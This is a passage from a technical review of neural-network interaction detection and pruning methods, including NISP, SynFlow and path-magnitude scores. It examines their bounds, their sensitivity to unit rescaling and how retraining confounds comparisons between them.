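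In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) look for features that meet at a hidden unit, as NID does, but drop the product of absolute weights. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection, starts with the connection of largest absolute weight and adds weaker ones in order. An interaction appears when its features and the output become connected, and disappears when another feature joins them. The interaction's strength is the difference between the weight thresholds at these two points. A path therefore counts only once its weakest connection is added, however large its other weights are.

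Liu and colleagues report better results than the leading baselines on several synthetic and real datasets. Their measure is not a bound on a gradient, so its success would suggest that a useful ranking doesn't need such a bound. Unlike NID's measure, it depends on the arbitrary scale of ReLU units, because rescaling changes the order in which connections are added. The two methods treat incoming and outgoing weights differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

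Recent papers still use the test functions of Tsang and colleagues. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) and *SCAN* (2026) both take F2, F8 and F9 and add 40 irrelevant inputs, which raises the number of possible input pairs from 45 to 1,225. A method that works with ten inputs can produce many false positives with 50.

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, argue that ranking interactions is not enough, because a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features even if the data has none. They class NID among the methods that leave the user to choose a cutoff, although Tsang and colleagues provide a cutoff through their additive model. Gao and Sun's method, LENS, trains two models on separate data and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the first one's interaction at a meaningful strength. In French motor insurance data,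 the second model reproduced 78% of the strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of the fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region.

On F1 to F10, LENS recovered 91% of the interactions that changed predictions by at least 2% of their spread, and it selected no false pairs. The 91% isn't comparable with NID's AUC of 0.92, which measures how well NID ranks pairs and counts even the interactions in F7 that barely affect the output. One could run the same replication test on NID by training two networks on separate data, to see which of its high strengths came from noise.

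Gao and Sun's results also suggest that RuleFit, one of NID's original competitors, could have performed better. RuleFit's interaction statistic divides the strength of an interaction by the total variation that the two features produce, so large separate effects can hide a strong interaction. In Gao and Sun's simulations, removing this division raised the share of true pairs found among the top 15 from 0.48 to 0.88. Gao and Sun used different models and data from Tsang and colleagues, but the division may explain part of NID's lead over RuleFit (0.92 to 0.76).

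## Pruning experiments

Pruning a network means deleting parts of it to make it smaller or faster. Pruning tests a measure of influence more directly than interaction detection does, because an experimenter can use the measure alone to choose what to delete. The experimenter removes the units with the lowest scores and measures how far accuracy falls on test data. The score is related to this fall because removing unit $i$ changes the network's output by at most the removal bound $z_i|h_i|$.

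Engineers usually retrain, or *fine-tune*, a network after pruning it. The remaining units can then compensate for the deleted ones, so the final accuracy depends on both the ranking and how well the smaller network learns. Enough retraining can hide a poor ranking. Accuracy measured straight after pruning is better evidence about the ranking, but most published figures come from retrained networks. Calculations without a named source were done for this report.

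### Neuron Importance Score Propagation

Yu and colleagues designed Neuron Importance Score Propagation (NISP) to prune image classifiers. A feature-ranking method, Inf-FS, first rates each unit in the second-to-last layer before classification, which they call the final response layer, from the variances and correlations of the units' responses to data. NISP then computes an importance $r_i$ for each lower unit with the same recursion as the absolute-weight score, but starts from these ratings instead of the output weights.

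The user chooses what share of each layer to remove, and NISP removes the units with the lowest $r_i$. A removed unit passes no importance to the layers below it.

The derivation starts from the damage that pruning does to the final responses. Suppose $P$ is a set of units in one layer. Let $D(P)$ be the total absolute change in the final responses when those units are set to 0, weighted by the ratings and summed over a dataset. For 1-Lipschitz activation functions, the finite-change inequality gives

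$$D(P)\le\sum_{i\in P}r_i\sum_m\left|h_i(\mathbf{x}_m)\right|,$$

where $m$ runs over the images. To minimise this bound for a fixed number of deletions, one would remove the units with the smallest product of $r_i$ and summed activation.

Yu and colleagues then take one more step. Activations are bounded, so some constant $C_x$ is at least as large as every unit's summed activation. Putting this constant in place of each sum gives

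$$D(P)\le C_x\sum_{i\in P}r_i.$$

The inequality still holds, but minimising its right-hand side, which no longer contains the activations, is a different problem. The units to remove are those with the smallest $r_i$.

### What the common constant loses

The constant has to be large enough for the most active unit in the layer, so it can greatly overstate the activity of the others. For example, across 1,000 images, ReLU unit A might have an activation of 1 on ten images and 0 on the rest, while ReLU unit B has an activation of 1 on all 1,000.

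| Unit | $r_i$ | Summed activation | Bound with its own activation | Bound with the common constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| B | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

NISP would delete unit B, even though deleting unit A could cause damage of at most 100, a twentieth of the limit for unit B. Unit A is rarely active but keeps its high score because the bound now assumes it is as active as its neighbour.

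The common constant also makes the ranking depend on each unit's arbitrary scale. Rescaling unit A by a factor of 10 raises its summed activation to 100 and lowers its $r_i$ to 1. The bound that uses unit A's own activation is still 100, but NISP would now delete unit A instead of unit B.

Yu and colleagues say that their measure takes the properties of the input data into account, but it does so only through the ratings of the final responses. Below the final response layer, two units with the same outgoing weights get the same score even if one of them never turns on. Keeping the activation term would have added little computation, because rating the final responses already requires running data through every layer below.

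NISP's scores also stop being strict bounds at max-pooling layers. NISP divides the importance of a pooled value equally among the positions in its window, assuming that each is equally likely to hold the largest activation. The pooled value has a slope of 1 with respect to the largest activation, so with windows of four positions the score can be a quarter of the valid bound. If the windows don't overlap, the equal split divides every score in the layer below by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

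### Damage before retraining

Yu and colleagues removed half the units and filters from LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Before any fine-tuning, the version pruned with NISP had lost very little accuracy, unlike a version pruned at random. They report the same pattern in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. These results are evidence that the ranking identifies units the network can do without, but random pruning is a weak baseline.

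A more demanding comparison used *layer-by-layer pruning*, which applies the feature-ranking method to every layer separately, using data each time but ignoring the weights above that layer. Yu and colleagues built networks of different depths, pruned 25% or 50% of each, and measured the error as the average relative change in the final responses, weighted by their ratings. The error from layer-by-layer pruning grew sharply with depth and with the share pruned. NISP's error was lower in every case and more stable.

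This experiment comes closest to testing the product of absolute weights, since the two methods differ in whether they pass importance down from the top of the network. It is somewhat biased towards NISP, because the error measure uses the same ratings that NISP passes down. It also doesn't test whether the product works better with or without the activation term.

Another comparison, NISP-Mag, changes only NISP's ratings in the final response layer. It replaces each with the sum of the unit's absolute incoming weights, then passes the ratings down exactly as NISP does. Despite its name, it differs from ordinary magnitude pruning, which deletes the units or connections with the smallest weights. On AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, NISP-Mag lost much more accuracy than NISP but did better than random pruning and than training a smaller network from scratch. NISP's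 final-layer ratings therefore account for part of its success. NISP-Mag's lead over random pruning also mildly supports ranking units from weights alone, although these accuracies were measured after fine-tuning.

### Accuracy after retraining

The main results all come from fine-tuned networks. The table compares NISP with other ways of reducing the computation needed to run the same networks, using the figures that Yu and colleagues report. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

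| Network and dataset | Method | Operations saved | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | NISP | 67.85% | 1.43 |
| | Skipping some image positions | 50.00% | 2.00 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | NISP | 58.34% | 0.21 |
| | Low-rank approximation of the weights | 51.50% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | NISP | 43.61% | 0.03 |
| | Removing filters with small weights | 27.60% | −0.02 |
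| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NISP | 44.01% | 0.89 |
| | Greedy pruning using the next layer | 36.79% | 0.84 |

NISP saved more computation than each competitor for a similar or smaller loss of accuracy. But the methods differ in more than how they rank units. Some don't remove units at all, and the savings also depend on which layers the user prunes. Yu and colleagues saved 40.12% of AlexNet's operations with no loss of accuracy by pruning only two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

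The retraining was also long. The pruned AlexNet had 90 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning, as many as the ResNets had for their full training on ImageNet. Randomly pruned networks had the same fine-tuning and ended up less accurate, so the ranking did matter. But the experiments can't separate how much of the remaining accuracy came from choosing the right units and how much came from relearning.

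### SynFlow

Tanaka and colleagues' method, SynFlow, uses absolute path weights to prune a network before training. It scores each connection by summing the absolute path weights of all input-to-output paths that pass through it. To compute the scores without training data, SynFlow replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in a list of ones, and multiplies each weight by the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to that weight.

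SynFlow is designed to avoid *layer collapse*, in which pruning removes every connection in one layer and disconnects the input from the output. Tanaka and colleagues trace this failure to a conservation law. For SynFlow and a family of related scores, the connections entering a ReLU unit have the same total score as those leaving it. In a network without biases, the total score is also the same for every layer.

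The three-layer example network shows this if its two first-layer activations serve as the inputs:

| Connections | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Into the second layer | 4, 2, 7, 14 | 27 |
| Into the third layer | 3, 3, 3, 18 | 27 |
| Into the output | 6, 21 | 27 |

The scores in each layer add up to the same total, the network's 1-path-norm, so a layer with 1,000 times as many connections as another has an average score 1,000 times lower. Removing all the lowest-scoring connections at once can therefore delete the largest layer entirely. SynFlow instead prunes in 100 rounds and recomputes the scores after each. As a layer shrinks, its total is divided among fewer connections, and their scores rise relative to those in other layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that if scores are positive and have the same total in every layer, pruning never deletes a whole layer when this is avoidable,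 provided each round removes a small enough part of the total.

Summing the scores of the connections entering a unit gives a score for the unit. In the example, the second-layer units get $4+2=6$ and $7+14=21$. Each total is the unit's absolute-weight score multiplied by the sum of absolute path weights leading into it, here $4\times1.5$ and $7\times3$. If there are no biases and no input exceeds 1 in size, the second factor is an upper limit on the unit's activation, so the total is an upper limit on the removal bound $z_i|h_i|$. Like NISP, this score replaces the measured activation with a limit, but each unit has its own limit, so rescaling doesn't change the total.

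Tanaka and colleagues tested SynFlow on 12 combinations of network and image dataset, removing up to 99.99% of the connections. They compared it with random pruning, magnitude pruning and two methods that use training data, SNIP and GraSP. SNIP scores a connection by the size of its weight times the gradient of the training loss, and GraSP estimates how removing it would affect the flow of gradients. SynFlow did best when fewer than about one connection in 32 remained. With milder pruning, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better.

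### Which connections, or how many per layer?

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested whether SynFlow and competing methods choose the right connections. The experiments used milder pruning than SynFlow was designed for, mainly at levels where magnitude pruning after training still matches the full network's accuracy. On VGG-16, SynFlow kept full accuracy with up to 59% of the connections removed, compared with 93.1% for magnitude pruning after training. On ResNet-18, the figures were 79% and 96.5%.

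They then kept the number of connections that SynFlow removed from each layer but chose at random which ones to remove. After training, accuracy was as good as before or better. Giving the remaining connections new random weights did not lower accuracy either. SynFlow's useful information at initialisation is therefore how much to prune each layer, not which connections to prune within it. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling the connections and redrawing the weights barely altered the distribution of the remaining weights.

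In another test, Frankle and colleagues removed the connections with the highest SynFlow scores and kept the lowest. Accuracy fell, as it should if the scores measure importance. But reversing the ranking also changes how many connections each layer loses, so this result doesn't show that SynFlow ranks connections correctly within a layer.

SynFlow also deletes many whole units. It removed 31% of the units in ResNet-20, 52% in VGG-16 and 69% in ResNet-18 at the highest pruning levels where magnitude pruning after training still matched the full network. Magnitude pruning at initialisation removed less than 1% in each. Frankle and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. Suppose the first unit in the example's second layer loses its connection to the second unit in the third layer. Its absolute-weight score falls from 4 to 2, so the scores of its incoming connections fall from 4 and 2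 to 2 and 1. Those connections are now more likely to be pruned in the next round, which would lower the score of the unit's remaining outgoing connection. Choosing connections at random within each layer nearly eliminated the loss of whole units in these three networks, and accuracy improved on the two ResNets at extreme levels of pruning.

A path-based score provides little information when the weights are random initial values. The earlier estimate showed that units in a wide untrained layer have almost equal absolute-weight scores, which barely correlate with the squared gradients. When Frankle and colleagues applied SynFlow later in training, accuracy improved, and choosing connections at random within each layer reduced accuracy more than it had at initialization. Path weights in a partly trained network therefore help to identify the connections that matter.

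### A path score for trained networks

Gonon and colleagues apply nearly the same score to trained networks. Their *path-magnitude* score for a connection is the amount by which the sum of absolute path weights falls when that connection is removed. They also count paths that start at biases, so their bound on output changes covers networks with biases. When any set of weights and biases is removed, the absolute changes in the outputs add up to at most the sum of the removed parameters' scores, multiplied by the largest absolute input or 1, whichever is larger.

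The scores can be computed quickly despite the large number of paths. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) reports about $10^{53}$ paths for ResNet-18, but Gonon and colleagues used automatic differentiation to compute the scores of all that network's weights in 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for simple magnitudes.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, removed between 10% and 80% of its weights in one step, and reset the remaining weights to the values they had after the fifth epoch. They then trained the pruned network for another 85 epochs. In a second version of the test, they randomly rescaled the trained network's channels by factors of 1, 128 or 4,096 before pruning, while keeping the network's function the same. The unpruned network had an accuracy of 67.7%.

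| Accuracy (%) after removing | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-magnitude, with or without rescaling | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| Magnitude | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Magnitude after random rescaling | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |

Gonon and colleagues describe the first two methods as equally accurate, though magnitude pruning was ahead by 0.2 to 0.5 points at every pruning level. The guarantee therefore did not improve accuracy on an ordinary trained network. It helped only after rescaling, when magnitude pruning chose different weights and lost most of the network's accuracy at the highest pruning level. Rescaling factors as large as 4,096 are a severe test, and ordinary training may never produce differences in scale that large.

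All these figures were measured after retraining, and the test removes single weights instead of units. The test shows that pruning by path-magnitude leaves a network that trains well, but it doesn't measure how much the removed weights contributed to the original network.

### Small gradients and large contributions

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, point out that a unit with a small gradient can still contribute strongly. They gradually scaled the weights of randomly chosen units in a trained ResNet-56 toward 0 and measured the gradient of the output with respect to those weights as they did so. For some units, the gradient started low and rose steeply as the weights approached 0. A pruning method based only on the starting gradient would delete these units by mistake.

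The absolute-weight score doesn't have this particular weakness, because the removal bound holds for changes of any size. But NISP's final formula leaves out the activation that the bound requires.

Yvinec and colleagues compared several criteria for removing units from a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. Their own criterion, the last in the table, multiplies the size of a unit's weights by the size of the gradient and adds up this product as the weights shrink towards 0. The network's accuracy before pruning was 93.46%, and chance accuracy is 10%.

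| Criterion | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Product of the two sizes | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| Product added up as the weights shrink | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

The product of sensitivity and size did far better than either factor alone at the first two levels, possibly because each factor depends on a ReLU unit's arbitrary scale but the product does not.

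Yvinec and colleagues label these results "without fine-tuning", but their paper also gives 85.38% as the accuracy after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning spread through the pruning process. The results in the table may therefore reflect some retraining, so they aren't a reliable measure of how much accuracy is lost immediately after pruning.

In their fine-tuning tests, accuracy depended heavily on the retraining schedule. With 90% of the parameters removed, 1,000 retraining steps after pruning gave an accuracy of 77.2%, and 5,000 gave 86.39%. Spreading the 5,000 steps throughout the pruning raised it to 90.02%. These gains are larger than many differences between published pruning methods, so comparisons between methods with different retraining are weak evidence of how the methods rank.

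On ImageNet, SInGE removed 57.35% of a ResNet-50's operations and lost 0.1 points of accuracy. NISP removed 44.01% and lost 0.89 points. SInGE came several years later and used a different training procedure, so its criterion may not account for the whole improvement.

### Weights and activations in recent work

Recent pruning research includes scores with and without activations. Path-magnitude uses weights alone. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) combines weights with data by scoring a unit as

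$$\operatorname{Var}(h_i)\times\sum_j\left(W_{j,i}^{(\ell+1)}\right)^2,$$

the variance of its activation times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The paper proves that rescaling a ReLU unit leaves this score unchanged, whereas rescaling can put units in almost any order by variance alone.

Using the variance of the activation instead of its size gives a low score to a unit that is always on at nearly the same level. In the earlier example, an almost constant unit has an output weight of 10 and a widely varying unit has an output weight of 0.5. If their activations are spread evenly over their ranges, the almost constant unit scores about 0.0008 and the varying one about 33. The absolute-weight score ranks the almost constant unit higher. However, the variance-based score includes only the weights leaving the unit, so it doesn't measure how much of the unit's signal later layers pass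 on.

*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) also uses a score that is unchanged by rescaling and low for nearly disconnected units. The experiments remove whole units from trained networks one after another and track the test loss. Networks trained with an L1 penalty or a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low-rank weight matrices, withstood pruning best, followed by those trained with an L2 penalty. Networks trained without a penalty were the most fragile. How well a network withstands pruning therefore depends on its training as well as on the score used to select units.
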